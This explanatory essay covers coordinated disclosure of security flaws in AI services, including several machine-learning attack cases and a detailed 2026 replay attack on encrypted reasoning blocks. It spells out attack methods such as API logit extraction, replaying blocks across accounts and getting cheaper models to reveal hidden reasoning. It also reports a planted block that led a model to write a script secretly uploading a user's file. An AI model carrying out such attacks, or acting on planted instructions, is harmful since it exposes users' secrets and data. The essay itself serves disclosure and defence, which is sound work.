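# Coordinated disclosure of security flaws in AI model services: reporting, embargoes and reproducible artifacts

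## What coordinated disclosure is and how it came to machine learning

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it and publishing the details later, once a fix exists or an agreed or announced date arrives. It developed for ordinary software during the 1990s and 2000s. Machine-learning researchers adopted it around 2020 and now apply it to models that companies run on their own servers and sell access to. It fits those services only partly because it is based on assumptions about programs that people install on their own machines.

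### One flaw, from discovery to publication

A desktop program for viewing pictures might read a picture's dimensions from near the beginning of the file and reserve enough memory for that size before loading the rest. If the programmers forgot to check the dimensions against the amount of data that follows, a file whose listed dimensions are too small will make the program write past the end of the reserved memory, over whatever is stored next to it. The missing check is the flaw, or vulnerability. A picture that only crashes the program is enough to show that the flaw is real, and security researchers call such a minimal demonstration a proof of concept. An exploit does something an attacker would want, such as installing spyware on the computer of whoever opens the picture.

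On 1 March, the finder of a flaw reports it to the company that makes the program. Older security writing calls that company the vendor. The counterpart for an AI service is the provider, which runs a model and offers it through an application or an API (application programming interface, the channel through which other programs send requests and receive answers). The embargo is the period when those who know of the flaw keep the details from the public while the company works on a repair. The finder may also set a disclosure deadline, such as 30 May, 90 days after the report, and announce that the details will be published then whether or not a repair exists. A finder who instead publishes the details on 1 March, with no private report or embargo, practises full disclosure.

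Someone who finds a flaw can also tell neither the company nor the public. Boucher's (2024) Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes a market in which firms buy flaws and resell them to government agencies. The most valuable flaws in phone software sell for six or even seven figures. These buyers want the flaw to keep working, so users stay at risk.

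### Full disclosure and the compromise that followed

The first organisation for handling reports of flaws was the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in Pittsburgh. DARPA, the US defence research agency, directed its creation in November 1988 after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. CERT/CC is a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and the companies affected. It works with those companies privately before it publishes.

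Critics found this way of working slow and secretive. On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin opened Bugtraq, a mailing list whose policy was to publish flaws regardless of how the vendor responded. It had 2,500 subscribers by May 1995 and over 40,000 by February 2000. Elias Levy, who moderated the list from 1996 to 2001, recalled that vendors at the time were not making patches at all, so subscribers concentrated on how to fix the software themselves.

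Levy's recollection contains much of the case for full disclosure. Customers who have never heard of a flaw cannot demand a repair or switch off the affected feature, and a company that hears no complaints has little financial reason to hurry. Silence also helps only until someone else finds the flaw. If an attacker has already found it (security researchers call an independent second finding a rediscovery), the embargo keeps the victims uninformed without hindering the attacker.

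Opponents of full disclosure argue that most users can do very little with the details of a flaw until the vendor supplies an update, while an attacker of modest skill can do a great deal with a published exploit that he could not have written himself. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, wrote an essay attacking full disclosure as "information anarchy", and the term "responsible disclosure" goes back to that essay. The term implies that everyone who does otherwise is irresponsible, and Microsoft later proposed "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in its place. Machine-learning papers often still use the older term.

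Researchers tried to settle the matter with data. In 2004, as Boucher recounts, Eric Rescorla argued from records covering 1988 to 2003 that public disclosure did not obviously reduce the number of remaining flaws any faster than private reporting did. Ashish Arora replied that publishing after a delay gives companies a better incentive to fix flaws, and a year later he and his colleagues had data showing that disclosure made firms patch significantly faster. They could both be right, since firms may fix each known flaw sooner without noticeably reducing the total if the total is large enough. But Arora's result matters more to someone who has found a particular flaw, and it supports reporting the flaw privately with a set date for publication.

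Several organisations set such dates by policy. When a vendor refuses to act or does not answer, CERT/CC typically publishes 45 days after its first attempt at contact. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline. Under the policy Google described in 2015, the team publishes 90 days after notifying the vendor, or as soon as a fix comes out. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and passes them to vendors, allows 120 days. For flaws that attackers are already using, the customary limit is seven days. The 90-day deadline is a convention, and there are now plans to shorten it. Some difficult repairs have taken much longer than 90 days, and the finders of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in computer processors waited seven months.

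According to Boucher, by the middle of the 2000s this compromise had prevailed in the core of the technology industry over both the radicals who wanted every flaw posted to a public list at once and the corporate lawyers and defence officials who wanted the law to suppress disclosure. It spread slowly elsewhere. Volkswagen sued university researchers in 2013 after they had privately reported a flaw in the electronics of its car keys. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) presents a thought experiment in which researchers hold a flaw in the product of a company whose competitors also sue finders, tie them up in court for at least three years, and start work on a defence against the flaw only after an attack or public pressure. If the company behaves like its competitors, a private report leaves its customers worse off than immediate publication would. The choice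 is hard because the finder does not know whether the company will behave that way.

Private reports also often go unread. For *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), an investigation of personal data leaking through links in text messages, researchers tried to warn the services concerned. They got no response from 132 domains and could not reach another 27. One provider explained that it received so many scam bug reports that it had mistaken theirs for one. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) compares organisations that received a private report with organisations that did not. Its researchers examined 129 organisations from outside, sent reports covering 40 of them in March 2026, and looked again eight months later. About half of the serious problems were gone in both groups. The organisations were mostly operators of badly configured systems, not makers of software,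 and each report was a single e-mail, so the result may not apply to a large AI company with a security team. The study also cannot show whether public naming would have worked better, since the paper names nobody.

The argument over full versus coordinated disclosure continues. The Bugtraq mailing list fell silent in early 2021 and reopened under a new owner in August 2026. Jeff Moss, the founder of the DEF CON hacker conference, then wrote to the list to welcome it back and raised the question with its members.

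### What a hosted model changes

To repair the picture viewer, the company writes an update and then many people install it, some of them months late. A hosted model needs only the first step, because a change on the provider's servers reaches every customer at once. This mostly removes one traditional reason for withholding details after a fix, which was to give users time to install it. That reason still applies when part of the flaw is in software that customers run themselves, and to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep.

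Users can do less than before, because they can neither patch the model nor look inside it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives no details of the model's size, architecture or training method. After a public warning, customers can do little more than stop sending the service sensitive data or stop using it. This weakens the argument that publication allows people to defend themselves. The argument that publication puts pressure on the provider is as strong as before, and perhaps stronger, since only the provider can now fix the flaw.

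Flaws in hosted models are also harder to reproduce than flaws in software that people can download. Anyone can get an old copy of a picture viewer and try the proof of concept on it years later. A provider can change a hosted model or its API at any time without telling anyone, and the earlier version may then be unavailable. Outputs also vary between attempts because these systems usually choose their words partly at random. An attack that succeeds in one attempt out of five, on average, will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. When an attack stops working, an outsider has trouble telling whether the provider fixed the flaw, an unrelated update blocked the attack, or the attempts failed by chance.

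*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two sides of a dispute over how much AI flaws differ from other software flaws. One is that AI flaws are special because attackers exploit rules that a system inferred from data and no programmer wrote. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data reveals a vulnerability whatever the mechanism. The first view matters in practice when fixing a flaw means retraining a large model. It matters much less for a protocol-level vulnerability, which is a flaw in the rules by which an API and its clients exchange and accept messages, because the provider can change those rules as it would any other code. The encrypted reasoning blocks of 2026 are an example of such a vulnerability.

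### Three early cases in machine learning

At first the custom was a courtesy between academics. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. The researchers noted that the security community had converged on responsible disclosure, and they told the inventors of every defence before publishing. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and verified the results. The researchers believed that no deployed system relied on any of these defences, so the notice protected no users. Disclosure mattered more for commercial services, where a flaw could affect users.

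A computer stores text as a sequence of numeric codes, and different sequences can look identical on the screen. In *Bad Characters*, first posted in June 2021, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used this to attack systems that process language. In one example from Boucher's thesis, Google Translate rendered "paypal" correctly into Russian, but returned the Russian word for "father" when one Latin "a" was replaced with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. In another, invisible characters in an insulting sentence lowered a toxicity filter's score from 96.8% to 8.2%. A single such change noticeably degraded vulnerable models, and three broke most of them, including commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and open-source models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face.

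The researchers wrote to contacts at the affected companies and proposed defences, such as cleaning up text before the model receives it. They did not use bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws within a stated scope, because flaws in machine-learning systems did not seem to qualify at the time. More than two years later, Boucher found virtually no changes except in Google Translate, which by then withstood lookalike letters and invisible characters but still failed on control characters that reverse the direction of text.

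Boucher and his supervisor Ross Anderson also used closely related tricks to hide malicious instructions in computer source code, an attack they named Trojan Source. They reported it to the makers of programming tools, and the 99-day disclosure produced patches for dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories. The same research group, using nearly the same technique, got a prompt response from these toolmakers and almost none from the machine learning community. Boucher suggests several reasons: retraining takes time and money, data scientists aren't used to shipping urgent patches, and security teams and language teams each expect the other to deal with the problem. But Trojan Source also went through bug bounties and CERT/CC and drew far more press coverage, and any of these may partly explain the difference.

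The lack of formal reporting channels was part of the problem, and to some extent still is. Piao and colleagues looked for a way to report flaws at 264 companies that build AI products and found none at 36% of them.

**Training data from ChatGPT, 2023.** Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a prompt that made gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, stop responding conversationally and produce text resembling ordinary web pages. To check whether this text was memorised, they assembled nine terabytes of public web data and searched it for exact matches. They recovered more than ten thousand examples of training data with about $200 of queries. The attack made the model emit such data 150 times as often as in normal use.

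Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July, told OpenAI on 30 August, and allowed 90 days "following standard disclosure timelines". That period ended on 28 November, and the paper appeared the same month. In a footnote, they add that several independent researchers had found the underlying exploit in early August, before OpenAI received the report, and they link to a public post about it. Those researchers did not realise that the strange output was training data. Nasr and colleagues had not realised this at first either, which may account for some of the fifty days between discovery and report. The behaviour was therefore already public when the embargo began, but the embargo kept secret the fact that the output was training data.

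The paper's disclosure statement gives the length of the wait and the researchers' belief that publishing was now safe, but it describes no repair by OpenAI. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI had changed the model, blocked the prompt or done something else. The researchers also sent their findings to the creators of the open models in the study, copies of which were already on other people's machines.

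**Part of a production model, 2024.** Carlini and colleagues reported a flaw in what an API accepted and returned. At each step, a language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. It computes the scores by multiplying an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix with *l* rows and *h* columns, where *l* is the size of the vocabulary and is much larger than *h*. The *l* scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent directions. If an attacker collects the scores for more than *h* random prompts and stacks them into a table, the number of independent rows stops growing at *h*. This number is the model's width, which its maker may regard as a secret. In a test on the open model Pythia-1.4b, the count levelled off at 2,048, the model's true width. An attacker can also recover the final matrix from the same table, up to a linear transformation.

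The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens and let customers add a bias to tokens of their choice, which was enough for the attack. The attacker adds a large bias to four tokens at a time, which lifts them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. The attacker then measures how far each token's log-probability is from the reference token's, corrects for the known bias, and repeats this for the rest of the vocabulary. Extracting the whole final matrix cost about $4 for OpenAI's model ada and $12 for babbage.

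Carlini and colleagues worked unusually closely with the affected services. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable and sent advance copies of the paper to others that might be. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting anything from its models, checked the results with OpenAI, and then deleted the data. They published the widths of ada and babbage, which OpenAI had retired, but withheld those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models at its request. They did not extract the full matrix of the newer models and only estimated what doing so would cost. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before publication to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the paper suggests is to refuse requests that use the bias setting and log-probabilities together, since the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. Removing the bias setting would be simpler, but customers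 have legitimate uses for it.

In all three cases, someone else made much the same discovery at about the same time. *Fall of Giants* (2021) described an attack with invisible characters on commercial text services two months before *Bad Characters*, and Finlayson and colleagues found the API flaw concurrently with Carlini and colleagues. Three well-known papers cannot establish how often this happens, but they fit the view of Carlini and colleagues that malicious actors are likely to find a simple-to-identify flaw whether or not anyone reports it.

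The cases differ in how much an outsider could check. OpenAI confirmed the model widths to the researchers, but readers of most attack papers depend on what the researchers choose to release. An artifact is the code, data, logs and instructions that accompany a paper so that others can check its results. An early example is the website where Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues let visitors generate and detect invisible characters. At some conferences, a committee obtains and runs the artifact in a review called artifact evaluation, and the paper then carries a reproducibility badge showing which checks the artifact passed.

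## A worked case: encrypted reasoning blocks in 2026

Current language models usually write out intermediate steps, called reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show customers at most a summary of these steps, but send the full text to the customer's computer in encrypted form. In 2026, outside researchers found that the companies' services accepted this encrypted text in conversations where it did not belong. A cryptographer reported the flaw to two of the companies in May, and it was still there in July. A larger team then showed how much harm the flaw could do, and within weeks their attack no longer worked.

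### Why the reasoning leaves the provider's servers

Providers hide the reasoning mainly for commercial reasons. A competitor can train its own model on another model's output, which is called distillation, and this works better when the output includes the steps that led to the answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a small model scored 76.0% on a mathematics test after training on approximate reconstructions of the steps, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. The reasoning may also contain dangerous details or private data that the model leaves out of its answer.

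Many API conversations are stateless: the server stores nothing between requests, and the customer's program resends the whole conversation each time. Some customers also use modes in which the provider retains none of their data. In these cases the provider does not keep the reasoning text on its own servers, which would be the simplest way to keep it secret. But a model twenty steps into repairing a program still needs its earlier reasoning, so the provider sends that reasoning to the customer's program as an encrypted block, a long string of random-looking characters, and the program returns the block with each later request. This also saves the provider the cost of storage.

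### What the encryption guarantees

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption. The provider encrypts the reasoning with a secret key and uses the same key to compute a short tag from the encrypted text and some accompanying labels, called associated data. When a customer sends a block back, the service checks the tag and rejects the block if even one character of the protected parts has changed. So customers can't read the reasoning or insert altered reasoning into the model's history.

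A valid tag proves that someone with the key made the block and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the block belongs to the customer who sends it or to the current conversation. A block made for one customer will therefore pass the same check if someone else sends it later. The usual precaution is context binding, which ties an encrypted or signed message to one conversation, user or model so that the service rejects it anywhere else. For example, the provider can put an account number and a conversation number in the associated data and compare them with each request.

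The blocks of 2026 lacked this binding, so the services accepted authentic blocks out of context. Nobody broke the cipher or stole a key. Judging by how the services behaved, the providers seemed to use a single global key for all customers, but as of July 2026 no provider had published a detailed description of its scheme.

### Green's report in May

In his blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes coming across encrypted reasoning blocks while setting up an AI agent. He got an error about a signature in a "thinking" block and reasoned that nobody would sign such a block unless tampering with it mattered. His attempts to tamper with blocks all failed, but he could replay them, that is, send old blocks back unchanged. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services accepted replayed blocks later in the same conversation, in other conversations and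 even from other accounts. OpenAI's also accepted them across different models, while Anthropic's Claude models "got fussy about this".

An accepted block shows that the server could decrypt it, but the model might still ignore the contents. Green usually saw no effect when he replayed a block. In one test, though, he took a block from a session that had reasoned about a social security number and replayed it in a new session on a different account. GPT-5.5 included the number in its answer, although he had not asked for it. He could not read blocks at will. If he had told the model in the original session to keep the data from the user, it mostly followed that instruction after the replay too.

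Green also found a side channel, which is a leak through something measurable other than the message itself. A model that thinks for longer produces a larger block, uses more tokens and takes more time to reply. If the amount of thinking depends on a secret, an outsider can infer the secret from those measurements even if the model refuses to reveal it. Green demonstrated this with an eight-bit test secret, using ten trials for each bit. Context binding would not stop this leak, because it comes from the reasoning and would exist without encrypted blocks.

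He also tried to extract the companies' hidden instructions to their models, but got nothing reliable. The models readily produced such instructions, but he concluded that these were fabricated and that no hidden instructions existed when customers used the API. A researcher who extracts secret text from a model therefore needs a way to check whether it is genuine.

Green reported the replays and the side channel through the two companies' bug bounty programmes. OpenAI called the report unreproducible, and he sent his scripts, "but too late". Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications in side channels or replays but might change its documentation to warn application developers. Green thought this decision was mostly fine. He took the two replies as permission to publish and did so on 29 May. According to the post, he had started the project only the week before, so the companies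 seem to have had only days to consider his findings.

Green advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions or accounts, although he could not say exactly what harm this would prevent. He suspected that some request would get the models to reveal the blocks' contents, and he published the post partly so that someone else could look for it.

### The working attack

In early July, Panfilov's team, from several research institutes in Tübingen, the training programme MATS and two security companies, tested the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every Gemini model tested accepted blocks from every other Gemini model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from earlier generations. Claude models also accepted each other's blocks, except those from Fable 5, which only Fable 5 accepted. This was a wider range than Green had found for Claude. Anthropic may have changed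 something in the meantime, or the two may have tested differently.

The ability to move blocks between models mattered because providers train their most capable models more thoroughly than their cheaper ones to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues could get a cheaper model to write out the reasoning in a block that a better-protected model had produced. The secrecy of a block therefore depended on the least protected model that would accept it.

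A competitor could use this to collect reasoning for distillation, and a stranger could read blocks that other people had posted online. The flaw also let an attacker insert text into someone else's conversation. The team hid an instruction in a block and placed the block in a session with GPT-5.6 Sol. When the model was then asked for an unrelated script to add a slide to a presentation, it wrote one that added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to an outside server, and nothing in the visible conversation would have warned the user.

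The team privately sent the three providers full technical details and preliminary results from public data. It also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, in The Indian Express, dates the warning to July. All three providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers later found they could no longer carry out the same attacks. They published on 10 August.

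### Whether the recovered text was genuine

Only the providers have the original reasoning, so the researchers could not check the recovered text word for word and compared lengths instead. Providers bill for reasoning by the token, and the API reports the number used. The team gave each model 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, recovered the reasoning from each block, and divided its length by the length the API had reported, so a ratio of 1 means equal length.

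The median ratio of recovered to original length was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the original length. Luca Beurer-Kellner (2026), a co-author of the paper who works at the security company Snyk, reports these figures in a blog post with the same title as the paper. He adds that the recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries customers normally see. The cheaper model had evidently not just returned a summary or stopped halfway.

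But a copy of the right length can still contain wrong words. The cheaper model generates the copy token by token, as it would any other answer, and may replace a phrase or digit with something equally long. The researchers acknowledge that they could not verify every token. Their test also covered only programming problems, whereas the private data they later found came from AI agents' working sessions.

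Better evidence that the contents were real, at least for short and specific details, comes from a benchmark called ClawBench, in which agents carry out errands such as booking a flight for an invented person, Alex Green. His details are in a public file. Panfilov and colleagues recovered his name, passport, date of birth and payment card from a block in one such session. A model that was making up plausible text would be very unlikely to produce the same details. Together with the lengths, this makes it likely that most of the recovered text was close to the original, though it doesn't show that every character of a long password is correct.

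### What people had published without knowing it

Developers often post complete logs of their sessions with AI agents, to document their work or to let others reproduce it. The team collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning from them. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained a leak, but sessions averaged 47 blocks each, so 4.9% of sessions had at least one leak.

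| What Panfilov and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Blocks with at least one leak | 1,028 of 315,320 |
| Sessions with at least one leak | 328 of 6,708 |
| Headline total | 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials |
| Distinct items, benchmark sessions included | 912 |
| Items from real users' sessions only | 704, of which 64 were absent from the visible chat |
| Credentials named for real users' sessions | 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys |
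| Other data named for real users' sessions | 130 names, 36 postal addresses, 30 personal e-mail addresses, 6 IP addresses |

The headline figures add up to 549, which is less than the 704 items from real users' sessions alone. The totals may include different kinds of data, since the labelling scheme also had categories for web addresses and account numbers. Separating real users from benchmarks matters more than explaining this mismatch, because much of the personal information in the larger total belongs to invented people like Alex Green, and its exposure harmed nobody. The itemised counts for real users are the safest figures to cite when estimating harm.

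A language model did the labelling in two passes, first flagging anything that looked sensitive and then removing placeholders and variable names. The researchers instructed it to count a well-formed key even if the surrounding text described the key as expired or just for testing, and to treat doubtful cases as real. The credentials are therefore strings that look like working ones, and some probably never worked or no longer did. But the search covered only part of what people have published and none of the logs that companies keep privately. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets, which is plausible because people who intend to publish a log have a reason to clean it first.

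Asking an agent to remove secrets from a project before publication could even leak them. The model sometimes listed the secrets in its hidden reasoning to work out what to remove, and the user then published a log that looked clean but contained the list in encrypted form. Because users cannot read the blocks, they cannot edit them and can only delete them before sharing a log. Beurer-Kellner advises anyone who has already shared a log with its blocks to treat everything the model reasoned about as exposed.

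### Binding a block to its context

The simplest repair Panfilov and colleagues propose is to put the customer's account identifier in each block's associated data and reject the block if it arrives from any other account. This check doesn't require the server to store anything. It would stop strangers from reading blocks in published logs, but customers could still misuse blocks from their own accounts.

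To tie blocks to a conversation as well, the team proposes a chain. The provider computes a value for each new block and stores it in that block's associated data:

*t*ₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(*r*ₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes. The sign ‖ joins the pieces end to end, *r*ₙ is the reasoning in the previous block, and the salts are extra values mixed in. If someone moves block *n* + 1 to another account or conversation, or puts a different block before it, the fingerprint no longer matches.

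Customers have good reasons to move blocks around. They branch a conversation to try two approaches, delete old turns to save space, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. Tying each block to the complete transcript before it would break all of these uses. The chain ties each block only to its immediate predecessor, and for deleted turns the team suggests that the provider keep a few fingerprints so it can still check the order of the remaining blocks. The server then has to store some data, but much less than the full reasoning. The team also suggests that a service should never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break normal use, because a stateless client returns the same block with every later request.

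A chain makes the attack harder but not impossible, because an attacker who has a whole conversation can still replay it in order. If the provider allows switches to a cheaper model, that model must be able to read the earlier reasoning, and an attacker may get it to repeat what it reads. The researchers therefore also recommend training models to refuse such requests, and they call encrypted blocks at best "semi-hidden". Storing the reasoning on the server and giving the customer only a random identifier would keep the block from the attacker, but it would require more storage and a more complicated API.

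Better labels on new blocks don't protect blocks already in public logs. For those, the provider has to retire the old keys and refuse any block made with them. That also stops honest customers from resuming old sessions, so the team suggests a transition period in which customers can prove that a session is theirs and have its blocks reissued.

It is less clear what the companies changed. Beurer-Kellner writes that tighter validation has largely fixed the flaw, for example by hashing information about the session into the block so that it works only in its own conversation and with the model that made it. Anthropic's spokesman Michael Aciman was more cautious, saying in a statement quoted by The Indian Express that the company had "begun building short-term mitigations for the replay behaviors". OpenAI and Google did not comment, according to Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento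 nascosto dei modelli IA*, an Italian news digest that draws on reporting by WIRED. The digest also reports Panfilov as saying that some reasoning could still be extracted and that removing the risk entirely would require redesigning the APIs. The old attack no longer works, but that does not show whether the companies bound every block to its context.

According to Assodigitale, Anthropic also said that the research had not involved recovering encryption keys, entering its infrastructure or obtaining personal data from its systems. This is consistent with everything the researchers reported. The personal data was in logs that users had published, and Anthropic's API made it readable.

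### What each party could have known in May

Panfilov and colleagues write that, according to Green, "the providers" did not acknowledge any security implications of side channels or replays, and Beurer-Kellner's post repeats the claim. In his own post, Green attributes that view only to Anthropic. He writes that OpenAI could not reproduce his results, and he doesn't mention a report to Google. Green may have told Panfilov's team more than he published. In the public record, though, only Anthropic looked at the behaviour and judged it harmless, and its reply is known only from Green's paraphrase.

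Anthropic's judgement was defensible on the evidence Green sent. He had shown that blocks worked in other people's accounts but not that anyone could read them at will, and bounty programmes usually require evidence of harm. But the company knew better than he did what the blocks contained and why they were encrypted, and it could freely test its own cheaper models. Once any account could submit any block, the contents were secret only as long as every model that accepted the block refused to repeat them. By 2026 it was common knowledge that people could write jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The number of secrets in public logs was harder to foresee, because nobody had counted them yet.

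OpenAI may have been unlucky in its tests. Green found that models usually accepted replayed blocks without any visible sign, so an employee who tried a few replays could easily have seen nothing. Having the scripts from the start would have helped OpenAI. But after 29 May it had both the scripts and the public post, and Google could read the same post and test its own service. All three services still accepted replayed blocks in early July.

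The amount of work the repair required should also count in judging the delay. Binding blocks to conversations meant redesigning features that customers used, and a company could reasonably ask for evidence of harm before doing that. Binding them to accounts was easy, according to the second team, and would have protected the developers whose passwords were in public logs. Green advised both changes in May, and there was reason to make at least the easier one even without a working attack.

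The second team's paper builds openly on Green's work, and Green wrote in an update of 11 August that his post had inspired the researchers. The case therefore shows how quickly a published hint can lead to an attack, and it does not count as an independent rediscovery.

Others may have been working on the same thing. Beurer-Kellner says many researchers came forward with similar techniques after publication, but he does not say when they discovered them. In *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026), OpenAI describes a campaign dating from July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts. Those figures are equally consistent with replayed blocks and with direct attempts to persuade the models to reveal their reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues had noticed that Moonshot's model Kimi K3 shifted towards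 the style of Claude Opus 4.8 when they started it off with a little of Opus's recovered reasoning. They caution that this cannot establish distillation, and even proof of distillation would not show how Moonshot had obtained the text.

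## Deciding whether a finding is reportable and permitted

A company may respond to a report of odd behaviour in its model service as Anthropic responded to Green, by saying that the behaviour has no security implications. A finder can often predict this response by asking four questions about the finding before reporting it. Separately, the finder should confirm that the company permits the testing before starting it.

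### Four questions about a finding

**Which security property fails?** Security engineers usually name confidentiality (only the right people can read something), integrity (only the right people can change it) and availability (the service works when its users need it). Authorisation limits what each account may do, which protects the first two. If none of these fails, the finding may still be a problem, but a security team is unlikely to treat it as a vulnerability.

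Whether a finding is reportable depends partly on who suffers the harm. The victim may be another customer, whose data the attacker reads, or the provider, whose secrets leak. If the flaw affects only the person who typed the prompt, most programmes will reject the report. It is harder to decide when the victim has no connection with the service, such as a company attacked with malware the model helped to write.

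The cause of a flaw can be in the protocol, in the software around the model (caches, filters, the tools an agent can use) or in the model's learned behaviour. Its location largely determines who at the company could fix it.

**Does a discrete repair exist?** A discrete repair is a specific change that the provider can make and a tester can verify, such as adding a check that compares two account numbers. Training a model to refuse more often usually lowers an attack's success rate, but there is no clear point at which the flaw is gone.

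Three invented findings show how the answers combine. In the first, a chat service lets customers export a conversation as a signed file and load it again later. A researcher with two accounts exports a file from one, loads it into the other, and finds that the model there answers questions about the first account's conversation. Confidentiality and authorisation fail, and the victim is whoever exported the file. The service checks the file's signature but not its owner, so the cause is in the protocol, and one extra check would fix it. An attacker would first need a copy of the file, which makes the flaw less severe, but it is still a real flaw and the researcher should report it to the company's security programme.

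The next service caches recently processed text, so it replies faster to a prompt that begins like a recent one. All customers share the cache. A researcher can therefore guess at another company's confidential instructions, send the guess, and learn from a fast reply that someone recently used the same words. This breaches confidentiality, but only for text the attacker can guess. The flaw is in the software around the model, and the provider can fix it by giving each customer a separate cache, though this would make the service somewhat slower. The finding is reportable if the researcher can show that the time difference stands out from ordinary network delays and that a realistic secret can be guessed. Green's side channel is harder to classify because no single check would remove it.

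In the last example, a user gets a model to explain how to pick a common door lock by asking for a scene in a novel. Library books contain the same explanation. No security property fails, nobody is worse off, and many rewordings would still work if this prompt were blocked. Reporting it through the app's feedback button is enough. That would change if the same wording also got the model to discuss many dangerous topics, because the method would then matter more than the lock-picking instructions.

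### What companies say they accept

Piao and colleagues provide the best evidence on how companies answer such questions. They took the AI products that the market-research firm Gartner lists in nine categories and grouped them by company, which gave a sample of 264 companies. The sample includes makers of models, applications and training tools, but not firms that only put a chatbot on their website. For each company, they looked for a security contact file, searched three bounty platforms and the web, and then checked the company's own site.

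They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% published rules for reporting but paid nothing, and the remaining 21 companies offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws or products in their policies. Model makers did better than average, with about half mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel.

The researchers split the AI-related text of those 48 policies into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One researcher then labelled the rest. The passages contained 140 mentions of particular kinds of flaw, each either in or out of scope.

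| Kind of flaw in the policies that Piao and colleagues studied | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of a security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying secret parts of a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text a model reads) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
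| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The denominators are small. The 27% for jailbreaking is three mentions out of eleven, and most of the 264 companies do not mention jailbreaks at all. A difference of a few percentage points between two rows is not meaningful, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss.

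The categories also overlap. A hidden instruction in an e-mail that makes an assistant forward a customer's files is a prompt injection, but it is also unauthorised access to data, and all nine policies that listed such access accepted it. A finder therefore does better to open the report with what the attacker obtained than with the name of the technique. The companies' stated reasons for exclusion support this. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said that the behaviour was expected, and five said that such findings could not be reproduced reliably.

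Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 companies "proactive" because these clarify how to report AI flaws. Only nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain their rules in detail. Another 29 only add AI products or flaws to existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, direct AI issues to a separate address and pay nothing for them. The 115 "silent" companies have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies for AI. The label "restrictive" is misleading for most of the 103 companies in the third profile, because 96 have no channel and only seven explicitly refused AI reports.

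A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy does not mention them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had such a policy, yet it had patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code on a user's machine. When a company's policy does not mention AI flaws, a finder should report a serious one as an ordinary security flaw.

### Whether AI flaws need rules of their own

Those who judge a flaw only by its outcome see no need for new policies. The top row of the table supports them, since policies that mention AI flaws nearly always accept those that break an ordinary security goal. Piao and colleagues compare the remaining categories to a spelling checker correcting abusive messages, which nobody expects its maker to prevent. On this view, the expectation that AI companies should prevent more kinds of harm is new, but it does not change what a vulnerability is. The 82% of companies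 without AI-specific rules seem to take this view, although some may not have considered the question.

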